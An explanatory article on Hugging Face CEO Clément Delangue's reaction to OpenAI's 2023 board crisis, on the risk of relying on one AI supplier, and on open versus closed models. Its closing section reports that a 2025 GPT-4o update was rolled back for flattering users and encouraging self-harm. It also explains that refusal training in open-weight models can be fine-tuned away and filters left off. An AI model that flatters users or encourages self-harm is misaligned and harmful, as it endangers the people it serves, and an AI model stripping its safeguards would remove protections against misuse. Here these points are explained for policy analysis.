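# Clément Delangue's reaction to OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis

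## The crisis at OpenAI, and Delangue's position before it

Clément Delangue is the co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, an American company that runs a website where developers share AI models. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and on 22 November it agreed to take him back. In between, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Delangue said the crisis showed the risk of relying on one AI provider. He had been making part of this argument, that too few companies controlled AI, since at least the spring of 2023.

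### OpenAI's structure in 2023

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and several others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Large models needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take outside investment. Investors accepted a cap on their returns. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post from a Columbia Law School blog, explains that they also signed an agreement that put the business under the nonprofit's board and tied it to the nonprofit's charitable purposes.

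Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had put in $13 billion but had no seat on the board. *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board* (Crouse, 2023) put Microsoft's stake in the for-profit arm at 49 percent. Shareholders of an ordinary company can usually vote out directors, but OpenAI's investors could not, as *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) explained during the crisis. Microsoft did have informal leverage, since it supplied the computing power behind OpenAI's products and OpenAI kept needing capital.

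OpenAI's board had six members in early November 2023. Altman, Brockman (president and board chair) and Sutskever (chief scientist) worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Any four members could vote to remove a director without warning.

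OpenAI has since partly changed this arrangement. Since October 2025 the commercial side has been a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit still appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and Microsoft's share is now roughly 27 percent.

### From the firing to the return

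On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. OpenAI (2023) said the reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as its chair and expected him to stay on as an employee, but he quit the same day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly learned of the firing one minute before the public did.

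According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff on Saturday that the board had fired Altman because of a breakdown in communication, not because of wrongdoing or the company's finances, safety or handling of private data. Murati meanwhile tried to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who also denied that the board had fired Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

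Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman a new research division of their own. By Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees were circulating a letter to the board. The signatories demanded that the directors resign and reinstate both men. Otherwise, they said, they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised "positions for all OpenAI employees", according to the text reproduced by Data Center Dynamics. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing three days earlier, signed the letter and apologized for his part.

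Published counts of the signatures differ mainly because people kept signing. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* gives around 500 at the outset and more than 700 by Monday afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives the latest and most exact figure for that day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, but allowing for any plausible error, a majority of employees still signed.

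The board gave in late on Tuesday and agreed to Altman's return. Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, reported the deal at 1:51 a.m. New York time on 22 November, when it was still the evening of the 21st in San Francisco, so accounts give both dates. The new board was Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Altman formally resumed the job on 29 November, and Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. In a message to staff that OpenAI published that day, Altman claimed that the company had not lost a single employee or customer, though customers who stayed could still have started looking for a second supplier.

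### What came out later about the board's reasons

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. They found that the firing resulted from a loss of trust between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had not foreseen that firing him would destabilize the company.

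The former directors have been harsher. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with its rival Anthropic. More came out under oath in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (Reuters, 2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that he collected evidence for the board for about a year. He also confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) covers Murati's recorded testimony that Altman told different people opposite things. Toner spoke of a pattern of behavior with no single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and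 trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman rejected these portraits on the stand and called himself honest and trustworthy. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle who was right about Altman.

Both sides agree that the quarrel was about trust between a handful of people and that nothing had gone wrong with the models. This matters to OpenAI's customers because even thorough testing of its product in October 2023 would not have shown a business that the company might come close to losing its whole staff in November.

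### Two ways for a business to use a model

In 2023, a company that wanted to build a customer-service assistant on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, used OpenAI's API (application programming interface). It opened an account, obtained a secret key and wrote software that sent each question to OpenAI over the internet and received the answer. The customer never got a copy of GPT-4, which ran on computers outside the customer's control, and OpenAI charged by the amount of text.

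OpenAI did not release the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. A company that sells access in this way without releasing its weights is a closed provider. It sets the price, decides when to retire an old version, and can change the terms of use. A customer's software can stop working when the provider's service does, even if nothing is wrong with the software itself.

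A customer using an open-weight model downloads the weights and runs them on computers it owns or rents, which engineers call self-hosting. One popular example in 2023 was MPT-7B, from the start-up MosaicML. Its roughly seven billion weights, at two bytes each, take up about 14 gigabytes and fit on one good graphics card. If MosaicML had closed, every copy already downloaded would have kept working. But the customer has to find the hardware, employ people to keep the system running, and do without the provider's later improvements unless someone releases them. In 2023, self-hosting also usually meant accepting a weaker model than GPT-4.

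In an intermediate arrangement, a hosting company runs an open-weight model and the customer still reaches it through an API. The host can fail too, but the customer can take the same weights to another host. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that with GPT-4 unless OpenAI licensed it to them.

Advocates usually talk about "open-source AI", a looser term that covers openly shared models, code and training data. Many of the models called that are only open-weight, meaning their makers publish the weights but withhold the training data or code. A customer worried about losing its supplier mainly needs the weights and a license to use them, while an outside researcher who wants to know what went into a model also needs the data and code.

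### Hugging Face in November 2023

Hugging Face was founded in 2016. Developers upload models, datasets and small demo applications to its platform, and other people download them, mostly for free. The company also maintains widely used open-source software for running models. In March 2023 Delangue said the platform had over 100,000 open models, and in June he said it had over 200,000. By the autumn, Quartz reported that it had more than 300,000 and that more than 50,000 organizations used the service.

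Hugging Face earned money from a small part of this activity, chiefly by selling businesses computing power to run models on its servers and accounts with extra features. The research firm Sacra's profile, *Hugging Face*, estimates annual recurring revenue of about $30 million in August 2023. That month investors put in $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion, around 150 times the revenue, so they were paying for what the platform might become. Best of AI's news digest *Hugging Face raises $235 million from Google, Nvidia, others* (2023) gives a staff of 170, under a quarter of OpenAI's.

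When Delangue spoke about big companies, several of them were investors in his own. SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants back $235M round for open-source AI startup Hugging Face* (2023) lists Google, Amazon, IBM, Salesforce, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm and Nvidia, the chipmaker that agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face outright. Delangue also had a commercial interest in arguing for openness, because a business that moves from a closed provider to open-weight models becomes a possible customer of his. He was therefore not a neutral observer of OpenAI's troubles, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

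### What Delangue had argued before the crisis

In March 2023 Delangue wrote on Twitter that he would be in San Francisco and would like to meet people working on open-source AI. Three weeks later, on Friday 31 March, more than 5,000 of them came to the Exploratorium, a science museum in the city. Two days earlier an open letter had called for a six-month pause in developing the largest models, and people were debating who should control them. Delangue told the crowd that open science and open source were a way to a future with "less concentration of power in the hands of a few", as VentureBeat reported. He added that companies had built the current systems on research that other people had published freely, and that without it the field might be decades behind.

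In June, Delangue told Perrigo (2023), in *Hugging Face*, a short profile for *TIME*, that the biggest risk in AI was to have "power and understanding controlled and concentrated in the hands of a few". His complaint about understanding was partly that outsiders could not study the leading systems. He developed this point the next day, 22 June, before the science committee of the US House of Representatives.

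*Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (Delangue, 2023) describes a field "dominated by a few high-resource organizations" that give little or no open access to their new systems. Delangue's best example of what access makes possible is watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical trace in machine-written text so that software can later recognize it. Researchers at the University of Maryland worked on the technique with OPT, a language model that Meta had released. The method changes how a model chooses each next word, which is hard to do from outside a closed system. Delangue also gives the example of a Stanford assessment of how well AI developers met the European Union's planned AI rules, but it is less convincing as independent evidence because the only developer to score above 75 percent was BigScience, Hugging Face's own project.

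Delangue wrote that a fully open system can attract malicious actors and that a fully closed one can hide illegal or harmful data from auditors. He proposed a middle course, "ethical openness", that combined thorough documentation, community moderation and limits on who could download sensitive models. He also asked for public money for computing so that universities and small firms could take part. At the hearing, he urged Congress to regulate particular risky uses of AI and leave the general technology alone, as it had with software.

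He made the political point more bluntly in his spoken statement, saying that openness gives civil society, universities and policymakers what they need to "counterbalance the power of big private companies", according to the transcript in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). CDIA's *Topics and Issues* lists him among the guests at the Senate's first AI Insight Forum in September, along with Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On a Politico podcast that autumn, *The Hugging Face case for open AI*, he argued that open models were necessary to keep the big technology companies from gaining even more market power.

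These arguments were mostly about who in society gets to build AI, inspect it and profit from it. The written testimony doesn't discuss what happens to a business whose AI supplier suddenly collapses. Shahin Farshchi, whose venture capital firm had invested in both Hugging Face and MosaicML, came closest of the witnesses that day to the customer's point of view. He told the committee that MosaicML, unlike OpenAI, handed over its models "entirely, as opposed to through an application programming interface", and that customers could therefore keep their data private. His concern was still privacy, and the supplier's survival became an obvious worry only with the events of November.

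## What Delangue said, and whether the argument holds

### The CNBC interview

Delangue discussed the customer's worry in an interview with the business channel CNBC, about a week after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Bawaba AI places his remarks 11 days after the firing, on 28 November, and Business Insider India's *Sam Altman chaos helped OpenAI rivals, says Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2023) quoted them the next day. He said many companies were now wondering about the risk of "outsourcing their AI to just one AI provider". He called this a "single point of failure for them — a little bit for the field too", using an engineering term for a part whose failure stops everything that depends on it. He said the companies were investigating other solutions.

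This is the only firm record of his reaction. Searches found no posts by him from 17 to 30 November, and CNBC's 22 November quote from Hugging Face came from his co-founder, Thomas Wolf. In a December Quartz profile, Delangue had returned to his older argument that more companies should publish their models and data "so that everyone can understand and build AI themselves".

Delangue's CNBC remarks are milder than his testimony to Congress. He mostly described what customers were thinking, and he hedged his claim about the field. He didn't mention open models in the quoted remarks, and some companies that sold closed models said the same thing.

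### The risk to customers and the risk to the field

The claim about customers has five steps:

1. A business builds a product that depends on one provider's API.
2. If the provider stops answering, the product stops too, because the business has no copy of the model.
3. The provider can stop for reasons that the business can neither foresee nor influence.
4. Switching to another model takes time. Engineers have to rewrite prompts and repeat tests, and the company needs a new contract.
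5. A business that can't do without the product for that long should therefore have an alternative ready beforehand.

The first two steps describe how an API works. The board crisis was a vivid example of the third. On the fourth, Arjun Bansal, whose company Log10 makes tools for developers who build on language models, told CNBC that customers were asking how to try other providers "with minimal disruption to how their code is set up". PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Shakeup Has Companies Seeking Alternatives* reported the remark. The last step holds for only some businesses, depending on what an interruption would cost them and what the alternative costs.

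The claim about the field needs different premises because it concerns many companies depending on the same provider at once. Hundreds of start-ups had built on OpenAI's models, according to NBC10 Boston's *After closed door OpenAI drama, open source AI backed by Nvidia*. If OpenAI had stopped, they would all have lost their supplier on the same day and turned to the same few rivals. Those rivals might not have had enough computing power to serve them all, so even a start-up with a seemingly sound backup plan could have had to wait.

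The field also depended on OpenAI for know-how. OpenAI had not published how it built GPT-4, so outsiders couldn't simply have continued the work. But its employees knew how, and Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. A collapse would probably have moved most of that knowledge into a much larger company rather than destroyed it. That outcome is closer to the concentration of power Delangue had complained about in June than to a single point of failure. Anthropic, Google, Cohere and Meta also had capable models by then, so his "a little bit" seems about right.

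### How much a second supplier helps

An example with invented numbers shows what diversifying can and can't do. Suppose that each of two providers has a 3% chance per year of failing for reasons of its own. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance of a shared cause that stops both, such as a fault at a cloud company whose servers they both use, and that these three events are independent of one another. A business with one provider avoids failure only if neither the provider's own trouble nor the shared cause strikes, so its chance of failure is

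1 − (0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 4.9%.

A business with two providers loses both if the shared cause strikes, or if it doesn't and both happen to fail separately in the same year. (The sum slightly overstates the risk, since the two separate failures might come months apart.) The chance is

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.03 × 0.03) ≈ 2.1%.

The second provider cuts the risk by more than half. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so a third provider would only lower it to about 2.0%. Multiplying 4.9% by 4.9% ignores the shared cause and gives 0.24%, which is too low by a factor of more than eight.

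This assumes that either provider can do the whole job. If the product needs both, for example one to draft answers and the other to check them, the chance that something stops it rises to about 7.8%.

Whether the second provider is worth having depends on how much a failure would cost. If a failure would cost the business $1 million, the reduction is worth about $28,500 a year on average, which wouldn't pay for one engineer to keep the backup working. For a bank that would lose $100 million, the same reduction is worth about $2.9 million a year.

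The argument so far applies even if both providers are closed. The case for open weights also depends on nobody being able to withdraw a downloaded copy, so that the copy would keep running through some events that would stop two closed providers. Suppose these events account for half of the shared risk, or one percentage point, and the business keeps a self-hosted model as its backup. If that model also has a 3% chance of failing by itself, the chance of losing both falls from 2.1% to about 1.1%. Even if the business runs the model badly and it has a 10% chance of failing by itself, the chance of losing both is only about 1.4%. But relying on the badly run model alone would carry a risk of about 11%, more than twice that of using one closed provider. On these numbers, open weights are much more attractive as a backup than as a replacement.

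### Three remedies compared

The example treats every failure alike, but a customer can lose a model in several ways. The provider may have an outage, withdraw the model, change how it behaves, or lose the staff who would have fixed and improved it.

| Failure | Second closed provider | Open-weight model hosted by a cloud company | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Covered, unless both go down together | Covered, unless the host goes down too; another host can run the same weights | Covered, but the customer can have outages of its own |
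| Withdrawal | Covered, unless both withdraw | Covered if another host or the customer has the weights | Covered; the copy keeps working |
| Changed model | Not covered; either provider can change its model | Covered if the host keeps the version fixed | Covered; the customer decides when to update |
| Loss of staff and future updates | Covered; the second company keeps developing its model | Partly covered; the present version still works | Partly covered; the present version still works |

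The last row matters most for the board crisis, because the threat to OpenAI's customers was a mass resignation. Wahba (2023), in *What OpenAI customers should do amid potential staff mutiny*, warned that an understaffed OpenAI might be unable to run its services reliably or develop new, secure products. A second closed provider addresses both problems. An open-weight model addresses only the first, because its users still need someone to develop better models, and a customer with an old copy can fall behind competitors who have switched to newer ones.

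Open weights protect better against withdrawal and unannounced changes. A government can block access to a model, as the US government did with Anthropic's latest models in 2026 (BetaKit, *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*). A copy on the customer's own computers would still run after such an order, though a law or the license could forbid its use. During the crisis, VentureBeat pointed out that users had reported over the past year that OpenAI's models were behaving differently as the company retrained them. This is a good reason to want fixed weights, but it has little to do with the board crisis.

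VentureBeat also wrote that open models have no single point of failure, which is too strong. A model self-hosted on one server stops working if that server fails, and a customer that rents an open model only from Hugging Face still depends on one supplier, though an easier one to replace.

Microsoft's Azure cloud service was a fourth option, because it ran copies of OpenAI's models. Customers who moved there could have kept their prompts almost unchanged and avoided faults in OpenAI's own systems. But OpenAI also ran on Microsoft's cloud, so a large enough fault there could have stopped both services. Future models would also still have had to come from the same researchers, wherever they worked.

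### Whether OpenAI's service failed

As far as the record shows, the board crisis didn't interrupt OpenAI's service. On Monday 20 November, Lightcap wrote that the company's products and platform were "operational and secure". OpenAI pointed to that statement when Wahba asked about customers leaving.

The next day ChatGPT did go down for more than three hours. Android Authority's *ChatGPT back up after hours long outage* (2023) noted that Altman and the board were negotiating his return at the time. Windows Central's *ChatGPT is down worldwide with widespread service outages* connected the two events in its headline, with a line about the OpenAI ship burning without Altman.

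According to OpenAI's later post-mortem, *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT*, the outage began during maintenance on a database behind the system that checks users' identities. Two copies of the database failed at once, and much of the service depended on them. At the worst point, 75% of requests to ChatGPT failed. Business customers probably suffered less, because the part of the API that returns a model's answers was "only minimally impacted", according to the status log that IsDown (2023) copied. OpenAI didn't mention the board or missing staff in its explanation.

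Two weeks earlier, an attacker had flooded OpenAI's servers with traffic, causing repeated outages of ChatGPT and the API. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Resolves Periodic ChatGPT And API Outages Caused By DDoS Attacks* (2023) also reports that Google's Bard chatbot had an outage around the same time. Nobody showed that the two had a common cause, but a person who switched from one chatbot to the other that morning could have found both down.

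Judged by what stopped working that month, the ordinary outages are therefore better evidence for keeping a backup than the crisis is. The crisis is still evidence of a rarer and worse danger, since nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. The outage on 21 November suggests what their departure might have meant. OpenAI's engineers tried several times to revive or replace the failed database copies before they got new ones running with outside help. Without those engineers, the models would probably have kept answering for a while, but a fault like this one could have lasted much longer than an afternoon.

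### What customers did

Many OpenAI customers took the danger seriously enough to contact its competitors. The Information's *OpenAI’s Customers Consider Defecting to Anthropic, Microsoft, Google* reported on 20 November that more than 100 had contacted Anthropic over the weekend, according to one unnamed person. Others had contacted Google Cloud and Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, and many were considering Microsoft's Azure. VentureBeat gave the 100 as a total for all four companies, but The Information's figure was for Anthropic alone.

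These companies mainly sold closed models. Azure also offered open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2, so some of the interest in Azure may have been in those, but the report contains no evidence of a rush to self-hosting.

Hugging Face reported a surge in enquiries, and Cohere's president, Martin Kon, spoke on 21 November of a "significant increase of inbound inquiries", but neither company gave a figure. A week later, Cohere's spokesman said that customers wanted "reliable business solutions, not soap operas". Both companies were describing demand for their own products at a time when businesses were already adopting AI quickly, and an enquiry does not commit anyone to buying.

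The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Turmoil Pushes Customers to Diversify*, published on 5 January 2024, provides better evidence. The Journal found that companies increasingly wanted other suppliers as well as OpenAI, though they weren't dropping it. After the crisis, senior leaders at Walmart reminded some technical staff to use the retailer's internal platform, which can switch between models, rather than go directly to OpenAI. The head of Aviatrix, a networking company, checked that its AI tools didn't depend on OpenAI and kept using ChatGPT. Blueshift, which sells marketing software, reassured worried clients that they could switch between OpenAI's models and Amazon's.

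This is close to what Delangue had described and compatible with Altman's claim that OpenAI lost no customers. But the crisis was only part of the cause. The Journal says companies had already begun to license models from several vendors, partly because smaller models were cheaper and good enough for many jobs. Morgan Stanley had planned to move to Microsoft's services well before the crisis, according to Wahba.

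Most of these customers were also choosing among suppliers, which didn't require open weights. Amazon's cloud business made the same point to sell its own products. Its chief executive, Adam Selipsky, said the events at OpenAI showed there would "not be one model to rule them all", according to *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* (Meyer, 2023). Amazon's new business chatbot used models from Anthropic, Cohere and Amazon itself. Apart from Hugging Face's own report, the nearest thing to evidence of interest in open weights is Bansal's remark that customers were also asking how to fine-tune other models, meaning train them further on their own data. That evidence is weak, because some closed providers offered fine-tuning too.

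Delangue's commercial interest in open models has grown since the crisis. *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue by July 2026, and Fortune (2026) put Nvidia's agreed purchase of the company at $13 billion. That interest is a good reason to discount the unquantified surge, for which the company is the only source. It matters much less for the argument about relying on one provider, which anyone can check without trusting Delangue. Alexander Kirss, an analyst at the research firm Gartner who has no model to sell, told Wahba that most organizations with a critical supplier plan for the risk of losing it.

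## How open-source advocates used the episode, and how others read it

Other advocates of open models had been drawing lessons from OpenAI's troubles for ten days by the time CNBC quoted Delangue, and several made much stronger claims than he did.

### What the advocates argued

In *Foundational Risks of OpenAI*, published on 18 November, the day after the firing, the technology writer and investor Om Malik warned against "placing all bets on a single entity". He compared start-ups that depended on OpenAI to those that had built on Facebook's platform, where Facebook was the only real winner. He said a start-up could begin with OpenAI and keep using it, but should also invest in open-source language models, much as Zynga and Dropbox had started on Amazon's cloud and moved to their own infrastructure once they had grown. Malik told companies with larger ambitions to look beyond any single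 vendor, and he named Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so his worry wasn't specific to OpenAI's unusual board.

VentureBeat did make the board part of the argument, saying in an article of 20 November that open models have no "feuding board" and that a business running one decides for itself when the model changes. OpenAI was trying both to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and to sell products to pay for the research. Those aims can conflict. The article added that most businesses don't want AGI and could manage with a model of a few billion parameters. OpenAI's customers were therefore exposed to a quarrel over a project in which they had no stake. This explains why OpenAI might be a riskier supplier than an ordinary software company, but any supplier with a simpler purpose could have used the same argument, including Cohere,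 which sold closed models.

Thomas Wolf, Delangue's co-founder, compared open AI to the operating system Linux. He said Linux was never at risk of disappearing when its creator, Linus Torvalds, changed jobs. The comparison works well for a model that already exists, but less well for the next one. Programmers at many companies can improve Linux a piece at a time, whereas a new model needs a new training run, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. If Meta had lost interest in open models in 2023, Llama 2 would have survived, but its users would have needed somebody else to pay for a successor.

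Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French start-up Mistral, told CNBC that open-source development was "the only validated way of making software collaboratively" and that AI was no different. He presumably meant that no single board controls an open project, since anyone who dislikes a decision can take the code and develop it separately. Users of Mistral's released weights had that freedom, but Mistral's staff trained its models and chose which to release. The company also had investors and could have had a board dispute of its own.

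The AI researcher Delip Rao, also quoted in the story that NBC10 Boston carried, called the ecosystem "too fragile to rely on a single company" and wanted companies to build on "disruption-proof" technology "that only open source can offer". But open models are not disruption-proof either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the safety organization Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, notes that when many products rest on the same few open models, a flaw in one of those models can cause failures in all of the products together. A closed provider can repair its model for everyone at once, while the developer of an open model can only publish a repaired version, which people may not install.

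IBM's research director, Gil (2023), opened *The future of AI is too important to be decided* with the 96 hours between Altman's firing and rehiring, and argued that "shared principles, not personalities" should guide AI. He then announced the AI Alliance, a group of about 50 companies, universities and research bodies that included Hugging Face. The organizers had been working on it for six months, since before the crisis. Axios reported in *Open source AI fights back* (2023) that the Alliance had no governing board or technical oversight committee on launch day. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate* that it had not settled what "open" meant. The choice of Meta as co-leader also seems at odds with Gil's line about personalities, since Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes.

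### Lambert's warning to his own side

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who also favored openness, worried that advocates would learn the wrong lesson. He wrote this in *OpenAI’s shakeup and opportunity for the rest of us*, published in Interconnects while Altman's return was still under negotiation.

Lambert saw an opening for open-source advocates. OpenAI, with Altman as its public face, had largely shaped how governments and researchers discussed AI safety, and its policy papers had gone mostly unanswered. Lambert expected the crisis to weaken OpenAI's message and slow the company down as staff left. He thought rivals would then feel less pressure to race, and governments would not need to commit to safety rules immediately. Advocates could use the time to explain how openness leads to transparency, inclusion and eventually accountability. He thought advocates, including himself,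 had been better at fighting back than at telling a coherent story.

Lambert thought one of the open-source advocates' strongest arguments was the one he called "trust me bro". A well-run company that cares about safety can still miss things because of its incentives and technical habits. If nobody outside can check its work, the public has only the company's word, and Lambert expected leaks and security holes to follow. He added that people at OpenAI and Anthropic had too much to do. He described even the method that made ChatGPT usable, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgments of its answers), as a recipe that worked rather than something OpenAI had derived from first principles.

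The board crisis confused this argument by giving people an easier reason to distrust OpenAI, namely that its directors couldn't run a company. OpenAI could answer that complaint by finding better directors, as it tried to do within the week, and still not let anyone check its models. Lambert also noticed that advocates had begun to present openness as the solution to corporate incompetence. He thought they would inevitably run into the same problem, because open infrastructure "is not immune to all forms of malfeasance".

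An open developer had trouble of its own within weeks. On 5 December Lazzaro's newsletter relayed a Bloomberg report that Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion and was a founding member of the AI Alliance, was exploring a sale. One of its largest investors had called for the chief executive to resign. Businesses waiting for the next version of Stable Diffusion had much the same worry as OpenAI's customers.

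Lambert's forecast of a brain drain looked wrong within days, when Altman returned and the staff stayed, so the pause Lambert had hoped for was short at best. His warning has held up better. WilmerHale found that the firing wasn't about product safety, so the crisis is poor evidence about how carefully OpenAI tested its models. The case for outside checks doesn't depend on whether the directors got along.

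### Other readings of the crisis

Several commentators saw the crisis as a clash of beliefs about AI, and many thought it was not mainly about suppliers. The Economist's *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) divided the industry into "doomers", who feared that AI could wipe out humanity and wanted stricter rules, and "boomers", who played down the danger and wanted faster progress. It listed Hugging Face and Mistral among those asking for less restrictive regulation. It also found a commercial split. The doomers were mostly well-funded early leaders with closed models, while the boomers were more often smaller firms catching up, which preferred open-source software, so each side's view of openness suited its business.

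Goudarzi's *A tale of two camps* (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gave a similar account, citing reporters at The Atlantic who saw the firing as the end of "a power struggle between the company's two ideological extremes". CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) concluded that the supporters of faster development had won, since Toner and Sutskever had left the board. It quoted the analyst Benedict Evans, who thought an attempt to slow AI down would end up speeding it up. Lambert had expected the opposite, at least for OpenAI.

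This reading explains the result better than the cause. The directors acted mostly because they distrusted Altman, though their worries about safety may have made them less willing to tolerate him. The label "boomer" also doesn't fit Hugging Face well, since Delangue had asked Congress to regulate risky uses of AI.

Other critics focused more on how quickly the directors lost than on what they believed. OpenAI had put a nonprofit board above the business so that the board could overrule the people seeking a profit. Romero (2023), in *The OpenAI Drama Confirms an Open Secret*, recalled that Altman had pointed out earlier that year that the board could fire him. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion piece, argued that rich investors had defanged the nonprofit, and that the new board was "entirely subordinate to Altman". That was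 too strong, since Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back in the deal and the new directors agreed to have Altman's conduct investigated. But the old board did lose the first time it used its most important power. Romero concluded that advanced AI will always be subject to the interests of those who pay for it. Openness is only a partial escape, because investors pay for open models too, although they can't withdraw one that has already been released.

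Employees had at least as much to do with the reversal as investors. People who could train such models were scarce, and Lazzaro (2023), in *Upended overnight, the red-hot generative AI market is suddenly up for grabs*, described rivals rushing to recruit them from OpenAI. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, welcomed this in his letter in The Batch's *Wild Times at OpenAI, Do Generative AI and Politics Mix?*, writing that "employees have power." It is hard to say whether staff or investors decided the outcome, because both pushed for the reversal and Microsoft's offer of jobs made the staff's threat to leave credible. Either way, releasing weights doesn't stop researchers from leaving, and Mistral's own founders had come from DeepMind and Meta.

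Ng's letter also contains the reading closest to Delangue's. Several businesses had told Ng that they were looking for alternatives to OpenAI's API to keep their own operations running, and he thought they would continue to look despite the quick settlement. Unlike the other readings, this one doesn't depend on why the board acted. A business needs a backup whether the directors were afraid of AI, fed up with Altman or merely clumsy. But that need doesn't by itself favor an open model, and Ng didn't recommend one in his letter.

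### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer cannot take back open weights after releasing them. This makes a customer's copy a good backup, but it also means the developer cannot take a copy back from a criminal, which is the main objection to open weights. Tse and colleagues accept both points, listing less dependence on any single point of failure among the benefits of open weights and also writing that such models "cannot be retroactively closed".

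Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. They can also leave off any separate filter the developer supplied to catch harmful answers. A closed provider can watch for misuse, block accounts or withdraw the model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from later that year, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, which the *International AI Safety Report*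 describes as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a determined person can find another copy.

Critics were already making this objection in 2023. Axios reported their complaint that an acceptable-use policy isn't enough to keep a released model from malicious users. Lambert's essay had counted it as a point for openness that users can easily fine-tune away a model's safety training, which would create liability problems for companies selling API access. A reader replied under the essay that people worried about AI risk should then be "strictly more worried about open source". Lambert was right that closed models have this weakness, and researchers have removed safeguards through closed providers' own fine-tuning services. But the reader's argument was stronger, because a provider can monitor such a service or shut it down.

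Steve Case, the co-founder of AOL, told CNBC that open-source AI lets start-ups compete with big technology companies and that its transparency would create trust. But he also accepted that "some of those risks are heightened with an open source system".

The advocates had published their fullest reply a few weeks before the crisis, in Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It has more than 1,800 signatories, including Mensch, Ng and Hugging Face's Julien Chaumond and Yacine Jernite. They call openness "an antidote, not a poison". They admit that malicious people can abuse open models, but answer that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They also warn that the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power.

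Scrutiny makes ordinary software safer largely because users install the fixes. Scrutiny helps less when the user intends harm, since a fraudster will keep the unpatched version. Delangue's example of watermarking has the same problem, because a person who runs a model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

How much this matters depends on what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report* discusses "marginal risk", the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Advocates could plausibly say that Llama 2's marginal risk was small. That argument gets weaker as open models improve, and many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that this has markedly reduced some models' knowledge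 of biological threats, but that one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective.

### Whether a board's power to fire the chief executive helps

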